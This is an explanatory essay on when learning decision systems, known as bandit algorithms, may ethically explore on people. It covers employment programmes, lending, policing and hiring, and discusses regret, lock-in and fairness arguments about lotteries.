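# When may a learning system that makes decisions about the public explore?

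## What does it mean for a decision system to explore on people?

A learning system makes decisions, records how they turn out, and uses the record to change its later decisions. Such systems can approve loans, pick tax returns for audit, set prices or choose which patients get a test. A system explores when it gives someone a decision that it does not currently rate best, to find out what happens. Nobody has much reason to mind when a website explores by showing one of two fonts, but exploring with loans or medical tests means treating similar people differently on purpose, and that needs a justification.

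Suppose an employment office uses a computer system to assign each jobseeker to either programme A, a course on applying for jobs, or programme B, a short work placement. Some weeks later the office records whether the person has found work, but it never learns how they would have done in the other programme. If A has the better record so far but few people have tried B, the system can pick A for the next jobseeker because A looks better, or B because the result would be informative.

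Picking A here is exploitation, which means choosing the option that looks best on current evidence. Picking B to learn from the result is exploration, which means choosing an option partly or wholly for the information it will yield. Computer scientists call each option an arm. A bandit is a system that repeatedly picks an arm and sees the result of that arm only. The words come from gambling, where a slot machine is called a "one-armed bandit". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay out differently. In some models the arms are people or groups, as when a tax authority chooses whom to audit.

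The word "only" is important in that definition. In an example from Slivkins, an investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did, and so doesn't need to buy a doubtful stock just to learn about it. The employment office can't look up the outcomes of decisions it didn't make. Similarly, a lender sees repayment only from the borrowers it approved. Outcomes that are visible only for people who got a certain decision are called selective labels. They are why a greedy system, which always exploits and never explores on purpose, can get stuck. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out that the best arm may do badly on its first trial and never get another.

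Researchers usually judge a bandit by its regret, the total benefit lost compared with always choosing the best arm. For the employment office, regret is the gap between the two programmes' true success rates, multiplied by the number of people the system sent to the worse one. With more than two programmes, following the definitions in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011), each programme's gap from the best programme is multiplied by its number of participants, and the results are added up. The office doesn't know the true rates, so nobody can calculate regret while the system runs. Because regret is a total, ten lost jobs count the same whether they are spread evenly across everybody or all fall on people over fifty, and whether a deliberate trial or a mistake caused them.

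### Three ways to explore

Designers have several standard methods for deciding when to explore. An important difference for the jobseekers is whether a method can treat two people with identical files differently by chance.

The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, makes a fixed share of choices at random. The designer picks a small number ε (epsilon), say 0.1. For each jobseeker, the system picks a programme at random with probability ε and otherwise chooses the one with the best record. Two identical people who arrive together therefore face a lottery with the same odds. The random pick can also be the favourite, so with two programmes the less favoured one gets 5% of the jobseekers. Its share stays at 5% however bad it looks, even after a thousand disappointing results. As *Online Learning* (2018) explains, a constant ε therefore makes regret grow in proportion to the number of people served,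 and the usual fix is to shrink ε over time. Early arrivals then run a higher risk of an exploratory assignment than late arrivals do.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses the evidence to set the odds that a person is assigned to each programme. In its simplest form, the system counts each programme's successes and failures. These counts define a range of plausible success rates, which is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many. For each jobseeker, the system draws one rate at random from each programme's range and picks the programme with the higher draw. When the result comes in, it updates that programme's counts. A programme with few results sometimes produces a high draw, so it keeps getting tried. The system therefore chooses each programme with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that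 A is better, each jobseeker has an 80% chance of being assigned to A. Identical people who arrive together face the same odds, but an identical person who arrives a month later faces different odds because more results have come in. Once the evidence is overwhelming, nearly everyone is assigned to the same programme.

That last feature makes it hard to measure the effects of the neglected options. Quinn, Caria and colleagues (2020), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, addressed this by mixing Thompson sampling with a fixed lottery. Their study is a close real-world counterpart of the employment office. They worked with the International Rescue Committee in Jordan in 2019 and enrolled 3,770 Syrian refugees and local jobseekers. Each person got a small cash grant, information on how to show skills to employers, a psychological nudge to keep searching, or nothing. With probability 0.2,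 the algorithm chose among these four options with equal odds. Otherwise it used the Thompson odds, so every option always had at least a 5% chance.

The "best" arm is best only on the outcome that the designers feed back into the system. In Jordan, the algorithm took its results from a phone interview six weeks after the assignment, when none of the three kinds of help had a meaningful average effect on employment. Four months after the assignment, the cash grant had raised employment among the refugees by 3.8 percentage points, or about 70%, but the algorithm never received data on this benefit, which was the largest.

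The third method does not use chance. An upper confidence bound (UCB) system takes each programme's average result so far, adds a margin for uncertainty that is larger the fewer people have tried the programme, and picks the programme with the higher sum. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe the principle as optimism under uncertainty, which means assuming the best plausible case for each option and taking the option whose best case is highest. Ties aside, two identical jobseekers get different programmes only if the record changed between them. Suppose the first registers on Monday and goes to B because B's margin is still wide. The placement goes badly, so B's average and margin both fall, and an identical jobseeker who registers after that result comes in goes to A. They are treated differently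 only because of when they registered and how the first placement turned out. Someone with access to the record could even have worked out in advance which date to choose.

### A/B tests, personalisation and error

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to one of two options with fixed probabilities. It also explores, in the sense that it assigns people to gain information. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, treats the fixed design as an extreme case in which people are assigned solely for exploration. A bandit changes those probabilities as results come in. He, Villar and Mavrogonatou (2023) describe the contrast as one between learning and earning. A company may want to know which advertisement is better, or it may want as many clicks as possible during the trial. Equal fixed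 probabilities serve the first aim but give up some clicks during the trial.

France's public employment service ran the fixed kind of experiment. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports that the service invited 102,314 jobseekers by email in March 2022, and that 18,947 of them clicked a link to consent. Each of them was then randomly assigned an algorithm and saw its job recommendations. The service sent one email, so no participant's result could affect what another received, and the experiment had an obvious end. A bandit used in an office's daily work may have no such end, because there is more to learn as long as new jobseekers and new programmes keep arriving.

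Personalisation also leads to different treatment, but for a reason that concerns the person. A contextual bandit uses facts about the person as well as past results. It may send graduates to A and school-leavers to B because each group does better there, so everyone receives the office's best guess. The system explores when it sends a graduate to B even though its best guess for graduates is A. In practice, a system often combines the two. The Jordanian experiment sorted people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work history, and kept separate assignment odds for each group, so a refugee's assignment reflected both what seemed to suit people like her and chance. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, reanalysed the data under weaker assumptions. Their estimates of the gain from personalising were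 generally more cautious than the originals, but they still found a gain among the Syrians.

A rough way to tell exploration from exploitation is to ask whether the system would have made the same choice if the office had planned to delete the result unread. If so, the choice was exploitation, even if it looks odd. If not, the system made the choice partly to learn from the result.

The same test separates exploration from ordinary error. A greedy system that sends a jobseeker to programme A when B would have suited her better has made a mistake, but it has not explored. An exploratory assignment to B need not be a mistake, since B may well turn out to be the better programme. The distinction matters for blame. After an ordinary error, an office can say that it did its best for the person on the evidence it had, but an office that explores needs some other defence, at least for its treatment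 of that person.

### What the person stands to lose

When the system in the employment office explores, it gives a jobseeker a different programme from the one the evidence favours, so the jobseeker probably loses some benefit. A patient who receives the less promising drug is in the same situation. The same was true of each participant in Jordan to whom the algorithm gave nothing, if some kind of help already looked better for people in that group.

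In other cases, exploration burdens someone whom the system could have left alone. A tax authority that audits a return it considers probably honest, to check whether its model of honesty is right, puts the taxpayer through an unpleasant procedure. Online platforms do something comparable. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta deployed on Instagram and Facebook against automated accounts that harvest users' data. Once a classifier flags an account, the system can do nothing, force a new login or impose a temporary ban. On Instagram it can also show a warning or a puzzle to prove that the user is human. The method derives from Thompson sampling, so the system sometimes tries a response because its effects are uncertain.

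In a two-week trial on Instagram in 2023, this cut harvesting by 59% compared with hand-written rules, with no statistically significant harm on either of the two measures of user experience. But both measures are averages over a population of mostly abusive accounts. Wilson and colleagues put the precision of their classifiers at above 90%. If one flagged account in ten was innocent, about 55,000 of the 545,949 accounts under the new system belonged to innocent people, and harm to them could easily go undetected in the averages.

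The same study gives some evidence of the harm that learning itself can do. When Meta added a new penalty on Facebook, which logs an account out and then allows it only one device at a time, the system's choices fluctuated widely for about a month. Until they settled, abuse was higher and user activity lower than afterwards. Another harm in the study came from an ordinary fault rather than from exploration, and would have occurred under a greedy system too. Engineers accidentally introduced a bug into an identity check that asked for photographs of the user's face, and some users got stuck, unable to complete it. The system stopped choosing the check two days after the bug was discovered.

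In many deployments the system only varies a message, and little is at stake. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25-day run of Thompson sampling in a quiz game with 713 registered participants at a German university, where exploration could at worst give a player an unsuitable question. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) reports on a guidance robot in a shopping mall that used Thompson sampling to adjust how it spoke to passers-by. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) compares two ways of choosing messages that encourage people to exercise, a contextual bandit and purely random choice.

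Testing prices can affect people more than testing messages. A shopper can refuse a high price for a song and lose little, but one who needs groceries has to pay the difference. The delivery company Instacart has tested different prices on different customers. Whitehouse and colleagues observe that some organisations are changing how they experiment, moving from A/B tests to contextual bandits, partly because a fixed test keeps assigning people to an option after it has begun to look worse.

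### The moral problem

According to Slivkins, bandits were originally applied to the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible. By that standard a bandit is an improvement on a fixed trial, but it seems harder to defend when compared with a service that was not experimenting at all.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised this question about systems that experiment autonomously. They noted that computer scientists had long run large experiments on users, but that the new systems were reaching transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend. In their talk on the paper, they set out three principles from research ethics: respect for persons, which means protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, which means keeping the risk to users as low as possible; and justice, which means distributing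 that risk fairly. A review committee can judge a conventional trial against these principles because the trial has a list of options, a number of subjects and a closing date. A bandit changes how often it chooses each option after approval, and someone may add a new option later, so it is much less clear what the committee would be approving.

In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on a workshop of about fifty experts, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) write that when decisions correspond to individuals, exploration means "sacrificing the well-being of a particular person" for the possible benefit of people who come later, and that this can be unethical. Raghavan and colleagues make the same point in economic terms. They describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one, because the system passes over the option that looks best now only for their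 sake.

How serious the charge is depends partly on the jobseeker's expected loss, which is the gap between the two programmes on current evidence. Early on, this may be close to zero. It also depends on whether the person comes back. Someone who receives an exercise message every day may get a poor one on Monday and better ones for the rest of the month, so the same person bears the loss and gets the benefit. The employment office may see a jobseeker only once, in which case any benefit goes to others. Even returning users may not benefit enough to make up for the loss. Lebedeva and colleagues remark that in short campaigns, exploration that helps only in the long run can use up much of the time a user has.

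The problem is worse than the word "sacrifice" suggests, because the office sees only the result of the programme it chose. It can therefore never tell a particular jobseeker that she would have found a job if it had not explored. After a thousand cases, it may know that B was worse and roughly how many people lost by it, but not which people. Any scheme to compensate the losers would have to pay everyone who was in the same position.

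Chouldechova and Roth raise two ethical questions about exploration. The first is whether some group bears more than its share of the burden. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study this question in drug dosing, where the burden falls on patients who receive an inferior treatment while doctors learn, and ask how to divide it among races and age groups. The second is how much learning slows if we hold it immoral ever to give a patient a treatment we believe to be inferior, and to whom the slower learning is unfair. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) finds that exploration creates an especially sharp conflict in medicine, because doctors have a duty to treat each patient as well as they can. Refusing to explore spares the current patient a treatment believed to be inferior, but people whom medicine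 has studied little may continue to receive treatment based on poor guesses.

### Three senses of "may"

Asking whether the employment office may explore can mean asking whether exploring is morally permissible, lawful, or accepted by the public. If it is morally permissible, the jobseeker who goes to programme B has no justified complaint that the office wronged her. Whether it is lawful depends on the office's powers and on what the rules about equal treatment require. The public accepts it if people who know about it are willing to live under it.

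The legal, moral and public answers can differ. A statute might authorise the office to assign programmes by lot, but a jobseeker could still have a moral grievance if staff already had strong evidence against one of the programmes. The law might also forbid a lottery that every jobseeker in town would have welcomed. The public can object to an experiment that broke no rule, yet be unconcerned about one whose harm falls on a few unpopular people, such as those whom a tax authority suspects of fraud. Evidence that exploration is permissible in one sense is therefore weak evidence that it is permissible in the others. At Meta, internal reviewers concluded that the terms of service, which every user had accepted, gave users enough notice of what might happen to them. That conclusion concerns notice and contract, and it doesn't settle whether Meta treated an innocent user properly if the system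 suspended her account to see what would happen.

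## What is lost when a system never explores?

An employment office that never explores can tell every jobseeker that she got the programme with the better record. But a record that comes only from the office's own choices can be wrong, and later results may never correct it. If they don't, the office will keep sending people to the worse programme for as long as it uses the system.

### Why some mistakes never come to light

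The problem comes from selective labels, which are outcomes observed only under some decisions. Repayment records, for example, cover only approved borrowers. Similarly, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a defendant in custody has no chance to reoffend, so a court cannot observe whether they would have done so if released. Public agencies have the same problem when they enforce rules. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2021) give the example of restaurant hygiene, where an agency learns how many rules a kitchen breaks only by inspecting it.

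A lender in this position finds out when it has approved a bad borrower, because the payments stop, but it never finds out when it has refused a good one. Experience therefore corrects too much optimism about a group of applicants, while too much pessimism can last indefinitely. The employment office is in a slightly better position because it sees some outcome for everyone, but it has the same problem with each programme. If B's early results overstate how well it works, the office sends more people to B and the average falls towards its true value. If they understate it, the office stops using B and the average stays too low.

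A greedy system can settle on the worse programme after only two jobseekers. Suppose that A gets 50% of its participants into work and B gets 60%, and that the office starts by trying each programme once. If A's first participant finds a job and B's doesn't, A's record is 100% and B's is 0%. A's record may fall later, but one success keeps it above zero, so the system never tries B again. The chance of these first two results is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, but other early results can also lead the system to settle on A. If both first participants fail and the office breaks ties with a fair coin, the system stays with whichever programme first produces a success. Counting those cases, the chance of settling on A is at least 29%.

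No real office would decide from the results of two people, and larger samples reduce the risk. With ten people in each programme, there is about a 17% chance that four or fewer of B's participants find jobs. The office may then never use B again, because A's record settles near 50%. With a hundred people in each, the chance that B's record falls below 50% is less than 2%. But an office that sends a hundred people to each programme to compare them is already exploring.

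Lock-in is hard for the office to notice because its forecasts for A are accurate. It expects half of A's participants to find work, and half do. Sellers can get stuck in the same way. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) describes proofs that a seller with no information about how customers differ may settle on a wrong price by always charging the one that looks best. Sales at that price match the seller's mistaken estimate of demand, so they never correct it.

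### The cost in jobs

Suppose the office serves 100,000 jobseekers. They would find about 60,000 jobs if all used B and 50,000 if all used A, so an office locked into A loses about 10,000 jobs. Since lock-in happens at least 20% of the time, a greedy office loses at least 2,000 jobs on average, though one office may lose almost nothing and another the full 10,000. With a million jobseekers, the chance of the bad opening is still 20%, and the resulting loss is about 100,000 jobs. Raghavan and colleagues call this weakness of greedy systems folklore among researchers, and state that with constant probability the system suffers a constant loss in every round.

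Even crude exploration avoids most of this loss. Under epsilon-greedy with a constant ε of 0.1, an office that has learned that B is better still sends 5% of jobseekers, or about 5,000 people, to A. Each of them is ten percentage points less likely to find a job, so about 500 fewer people find work, a twentieth of the loss from lock-in.

There is a limit to how far a cleverer method can improve on this. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that any system that has to perform well whatever the true success rates are must send some people to the worse programme. For T jobseekers, the number is at least about

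ln(T) / KL

where ln is the natural logarithm and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how much each result from A helps to distinguish A's true success rate from B's.

The calculation compares the truth about A, a success rate of 50%, with the false hypothesis that A is as good as B, at 60%. A success in A is 1.2 times as likely under the false hypothesis, so it is weak evidence for that hypothesis. A failure is 1.25 times as likely under the truth. Half of A's participants succeed and half fail, so on average each person adds 0.5 × ln(1.25) − 0.5 × ln(1.2), or about 0.0204, to the evidence for the truth. Dividing the natural logarithm of 100,000, about 11.5, by 0.0204 gives about 564 people. Sending them to A instead of B loses about 56 jobs.

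The logarithm reflects how many people a mistake could affect. After 564 people, A's results are typically about 100,000 times as probable under a rate of 50% as under a rate of 60%. The office needs evidence that strong because wrongly dismissing the better programme could send up to 100,000 people to a worse one.

Lai and Robbins proved the bound for the limit in which T grows without end. At 100,000 jobseekers it is therefore a benchmark, not a guaranteed minimum, and practical methods may lose several times as many jobs. The bound's slow growth is more informative than its exact value. For a million jobseekers the bound is about 677 people and 68 jobs, so ten times as many jobseekers add only 12 jobs to the unavoidable loss, but 90,000 to the loss from lock-in.

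Many agencies would run a one-off trial instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap with a conventional significance test (80% power), the office needs about 385 people in each programme. It loses about 39 jobs during the trial. But the trial misses the difference one time in five, and if the office then keeps A because it has always used A, it loses nearly 10,000 jobs. The expected loss is therefore about 2,000 jobs, close to the minimum for the greedy office that started with two people.

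Nearly all of that loss comes from the rule for interpreting the result. An office that simply adopted whichever programme did better in the trial would choose wrongly about once in 400 trials, and its expected loss would be a little over 60 jobs. But that figure makes the trial look better than it would be in practice, because the office could choose the right trial size only if it knew in advance that the gap was ten points. If the true rates were 50% and 52%, the same trial would put the wrong programme ahead about 29% of the time. The office would then get no more results from the better programme with which to correct its mistake, whereas a system that kept exploring a little could still recover.

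### Lending and policing

The employment office is an invented example, and each of its programmes suits everyone equally. Research on lending, policing and hiring uses richer models, but most of it is still proofs and simulations.

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that sees applicants' credit scores but doesn't know how the scores relate to repayment. It makes money if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. At first, the bank lends only to applicants above a cut-off score. It then fits a statistical model to their repayments and uses the model to decide who gets a loan. For each cut-off, the simulation drew 10,000 scores from a population modelled on American credit data. With starting cut-offs of 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting lending rules were essentially useless, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. Lower starting cut-offs could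 lead to nearly optimal rules.

The same paper also shows that a lender never arrives at the best rule if it starts out stricter than it should be and its updates never approve anyone the previous rule would have refused. Learning methods that change only in response to errors can behave this way, since the lender sees no errors among the people it turned down. But a model that extrapolates from approved applicants to people just below the cut-off may lead the lender to relax its rule, so lock-in is not certain.

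As a remedy, Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. They reject the simplest version, a coin flip for everybody, because it would mean releasing defendants at random. They prove that any chance above zero is enough in principle, though a very small one would make learning very slow. They also note that exploration needn't be random, since a lender could approve every nth applicant. The lender can go on approving everyone it already trusts and explore only among people it would otherwise refuse. An applicant picked for exploration then gets a loan that a greedy lender would have denied her. The lender carries much of the risk, although a borrower who defaults is harmed as well.

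In policing, the records can mislead. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled one officer who visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record. Any crime the officer discovers goes on the record and makes another visit to that area more likely. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting record and luck, and the system never learns that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols end up in the area with the 11% rate.

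Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California. Estimates of drug use justified sending 57% of patrols to the first and 43% to the second, but the model converged on sending all of them to the first. Adding crime reports from residents, which come in regardless of where police patrol, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Lack of exploration does not fully explain this failure, because the officer's choice is random and the system starts out visiting both areas. The system fails because it counts crimes without adjusting for the number of visits, and exploring is of little use when an agency misreads the results. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other. With that change, the simulated patrols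 settled near the right proportions.

How much is lost also depends on what the police are trying to do. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. If the police only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible, they should send every patrol to the area with the 11% rate, and an ordinary bandit algorithm would learn to do so. By that standard the runaway loop loses nothing, and the objection to it is that residents of one area live under constant patrols because of a one-point difference in crime rates, or even when the rates are equal.

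No police force took part in the study. The model also assumes that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail if this assumption is wrong. Chouldechova and Roth note that commercial policing models are generally proprietary, so it is unclear whether any system in use learns from arrests.

### Hiring

Employers without prejudice can still discriminate because they lack data, according to *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020). In the paper's mathematical model, firms take turns hiring one worker each and share the results. They predict skill from applications, using a separate formula for each group because, for instance, referees may write differently about men and women. The two groups are equally skilled, but if the first few minority workers happen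 to disappoint, firms underrate minority candidates, hire fewer of them, and so collect little evidence that would change their estimate.

Whether the mistake lasts depends on who else applies. If each firm sees one candidate from each group, the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that the firm hires the underrated minority candidate anyway, and over time the estimate recovers. If a single minority candidate competes with many majority candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks better. Komiyama and Noda prove that firms may never hire from the minority again in this case, and that the probability of this outcome falls only very slowly as the number of firms grows.

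The proof of lock-in requires the number of majority candidates per minority candidate to exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of firms. That means at least ten to one for 1,000 firms, and seventeen to one for 100,000. The paper describes this imbalance as small, which understates it. Smaller imbalances may also cause lock-in, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

No firm in the model has a reason to solve the problem. Each hires only once, so whatever it learned by taking a chance on a minority candidate would benefit only the firms that come later. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy for hiring people from groups about which little is known. The subsidy rises with the uncertainty and ends once firms have enough data for the ordinary variety of candidates to keep them learning without it. They are less enthusiastic about the Rooney Rule, an American practice that requires employers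 to interview at least one minority finalist. An interview can reveal skill that the formula missed, but the minority finalist can also displace a stronger majority candidate, so they prefer the rule as a temporary measure.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*. They obtained 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on paper, yet 90% of the interviews still led to no hire. The researchers trained two algorithms on the records from 2016 and 2017, then used each to select as many interviewees as the recruiters had from the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. One algorithm was greedy and selected the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other was a UCB system,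 which added a bonus for applicants unlike those already in the record.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Greedy algorithm | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| UCB algorithm | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

The greedy algorithm had the higher estimated hire rate, so these results don't show that the company would have hired fewer people by using it. One might expect this, since the UCB algorithm was still choosing some applicants to gain information during the sixteen months. The two rates were about the same by the end of the period, and Li and colleagues could not distinguish them statistically at any point. The algorithms differed more clearly in whom they selected for interviews. The greedy algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the UCB algorithm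 more than doubled it without any instruction to seek diversity. The UCB algorithm's estimated hire rate was still far higher than the recruiters'.

Exploration is meant to improve later decisions through learning, but the study has less evidence of this. Neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning in the real data, perhaps because the period was short. Li and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which they raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until the company would have hired all of them. Both algorithms eventually detected the change, but the greedy one took much longer because it rarely selected Black applicants. In simulations where a group of applicants became weaker, the UCB algorithm learned this and then selected far fewer of them. Its bonus therefore gives people from unfamiliar groups a chance to be assessed but doesn't guarantee them a share of the places.

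Like a system that never explores, the study also lacks outcomes for the applicants who were passed over. Neither algorithm ran live, so when one picked someone the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues had to use similar applicants who did get interviews to estimate how the interview would have gone. Being hired is also the company's own judgment of an applicant and may reflect the interviewers' biases. A live experiment that randomly assigned applicants to recruiters, a greedy algorithm or an exploring one would give stronger evidence, and Li and colleagues call that the ideal comparison.

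### When varied arrivals make exploration unnecessary

The firms that saw one candidate from each group recovered from their mistake without exploring on purpose. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen under fairly general conditions. Suppose that programme A suits jobseekers with long work histories and programme B suits recent students. A greedy office uses both programmes every week because both kinds of people keep arriving. Even if it underrates B, B will still look better for an occasional student, and her result helps correct the estimate.

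Bastani and colleagues call the condition that makes this work covariate diversity. Any estimates the office might hold, right or wrong, divide jobseekers into those for whom A looks better and those for whom B does. Covariate diversity requires that, whatever the estimates, a certain minimum share of arrivals falls on each side, and that the people on each side still vary in all the characteristics the model uses. If there are two options, outcomes depend linearly on those characteristics, and some further technical assumptions hold, the regret of a greedy system grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, and no exploring method can achieve a better rate.

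*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018), by Kannan and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A greedy system has no useful guarantee in the worst case, but even if an adversary chooses the characteristics of everyone who arrives, a little random noise in those characteristics is enough to make the average loss per person shrink towards zero. Raghavan and colleagues proved that, with this kind of noise, a greedy system that updates in batches comes close to the best that any method could achieve. Bastani and colleagues cite an empirical comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets, from medicine among other fields, in which the greedy method beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

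These results are welcome to anyone who thinks it wrong to give a person anything but the office's best guess, but many public decisions don't meet their conditions. Covariate diversity fails whenever one option could look better for everybody. In the numerical example, B is ten points better for everyone, and a model that allows for this possibility must include a constant term for each programme. Such a model can produce estimates under which A looks better for every possible jobseeker, and B then gets no more participants. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the condition implies that each option really is best for a steady share of people. That is plausible for two training courses with different audiences, but much less so for a new drug that may be worse than the old one for every patient.

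A new option is also a problem for the noise-based results. Kannan and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where each option has its own formula, as each programme in the employment office would. But *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) notes that this extension relies on the system starting with a substantial amount of data, and an office that introduces a third programme has no data on it. With more than two options, Bastani and colleagues can guarantee success only with some probability.

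Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee may be weak. The leading term in Bastani and colleagues' bound is inversely proportional to the square of the diversity, so halving the diversity makes that term four times as large. A greedy system may also learn very little about small groups within a varied population, as in Komiyama and Noda's model.

Finally, the proofs assume that the relation between people's characteristics and their outcomes stays the same. Labour markets change, and so do the people agencies regulate. Henderson and colleagues warn that an agency that relies too heavily on past information can miss new developments, such as a new kind of tax shelter or the first signs of a pandemic. A greedy system's estimate of B may have been accurate three years ago but wrong now, and the system can correct it only if it still sends people to B.

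Bastani and colleagues offer a compromise for decision-makers who can't tell whether their population is varied enough. Their algorithm, Greedy-First, starts out greedy and keeps testing whether each option is receiving enough participants of enough different kinds. If an option isn't, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method. Officials can also use that point to decide for themselves whether to explore the neglected option or drop it. This seems a sensible default for the employment office, because nobody receives a deliberately exploratory assignment until there is evidence that the office needs one.

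### Old records and natural variation

An office could look for the missing information in its files before exploring on anyone. Caseworkers chose the programmes before the office had a computer system, and they surely sent some similar people to different ones. If they sent one in ten jobseekers of a certain kind to B, the office can count each of those results ten times to estimate what would have happened if everyone of that kind had gone to B. Li and colleagues used similar reweighting for the applicants whom recruiters had rejected.

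The method works only if the files contain everything that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and the outcomes. This was plausible in the hiring study, because the recruiters never met the applicants and the company's software reduced each application to a standard set of fields, most of which Li and colleagues could also see. But caseworkers do meet jobseekers. If they sent the ones who seemed most determined to B, those participants would have done well in any programme, and the reweighted record would make B look more effective than it is.

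Reweighting also requires that every kind of person had some chance of receiving each decision. If a lender has always refused everyone with a score below 650, it has no results for them to reweight, and no statistical method can estimate those results without assumptions about how people below the cutoff resemble people above it. Old records are most useful when decisions were explicitly randomised. According to *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates*, data from any system that randomised each choice independently can be used to simulate any other system, without further assumptions. An agency can therefore reuse data from its past experiments, but collecting that data required exploration.

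Sometimes chance affects decisions without anybody planning it. The company that Li and colleagues studied assigned applications to recruiters at random. Among the 54 recruiters who had each assessed more than 50 applications, one at the 75th percentile for leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Some people therefore got an interview only because of who read their application.

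Li and colleagues first used this accident to test whether recruiters could spot talent that the data missed. If they could, the few applicants whom strict recruiters selected for interview should have done better there than the many whom lenient ones selected. They did not, which supports the reweighting. Li and colleagues then looked at applicants who owed their interview to a lenient recruiter. Those whom the UCB algorithm rated highly were more likely to be hired than those it rated poorly, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Because these applicants were actually interviewed, this result is the closest this research comes to field evidence that greedy screening overlooks good people. However, it covers only borderline applicants, not those whom every recruiter would have rejected.

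A computer system can also remove the variation that made such a study possible. Fifty-four recruiters disagree with one another, and each disagreement is a small unplanned experiment. A single greedy algorithm treats identical applications identically on any given day, so its records contain no such experiments once it has taken over. An office that automates may therefore have to explore on purpose just to learn as much as it used to from its staff's inconsistency.

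## Does exploring wrong the people it treats differently?

When two caseworkers send similar jobseekers to different programmes, nobody has planned the difference, but an office that explores plans it. The office sends one jobseeker to programme A and another with an identical file to programme B, which looks worse. If the second jobseeker asks why she was sent to B, the office can't point to anything about her that explains the decision.

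### Equal treatment and equal chances

She can appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a guide to research on fair algorithms, links the principle to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency". The principle applies to people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision, which here means everything that bears on how they would do in A or B.

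By itself, the principle rules out only differences in treatment. The office would satisfy it by sending every jobseeker to B for a month, although many more people would then get the programme that looked worse. So inconsistency can't be her whole complaint. She also minds that B looked worse, and would have little to complain about if the two programmes had looked equally good.

The usual defence of the office is that it treated both jobseekers alike, because both were in the same lottery. Under epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1, each had a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of B. This gave them ex ante equality, meaning equal chances before the assignment, but not ex post equality, meaning equal outcomes afterwards. Samaha (2009) distinguishes the two in *Randomization in Adjudication*, noting that giving each of 100 people a 1% chance of a benefit is different from giving each of them 1% of it.

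The philosopher John Broome gives an influential account of why a chance matters even to someone who loses the draw, and Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply it to algorithms in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. On Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and are equal in every relevant respect. A utilitarian can give it to either, and has nothing more to say about the one who goes without. On Broome's view, that patient still had a claim, and giving the kidney to the other without a lottery simply overrides it. A lottery gives her what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", the nearest thing to the kidney itself.

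Broome extends this to unequal claims. If one patient's claim is only slightly stronger, it would be odd for the other's chance to drop from a half to nothing, so he proposes a lottery with odds in proportion to the strength of each claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to a patient who would only lose a finger without it, and leave another patient to die. That seems more unfair than holding no lottery. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving part of the supply to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off.

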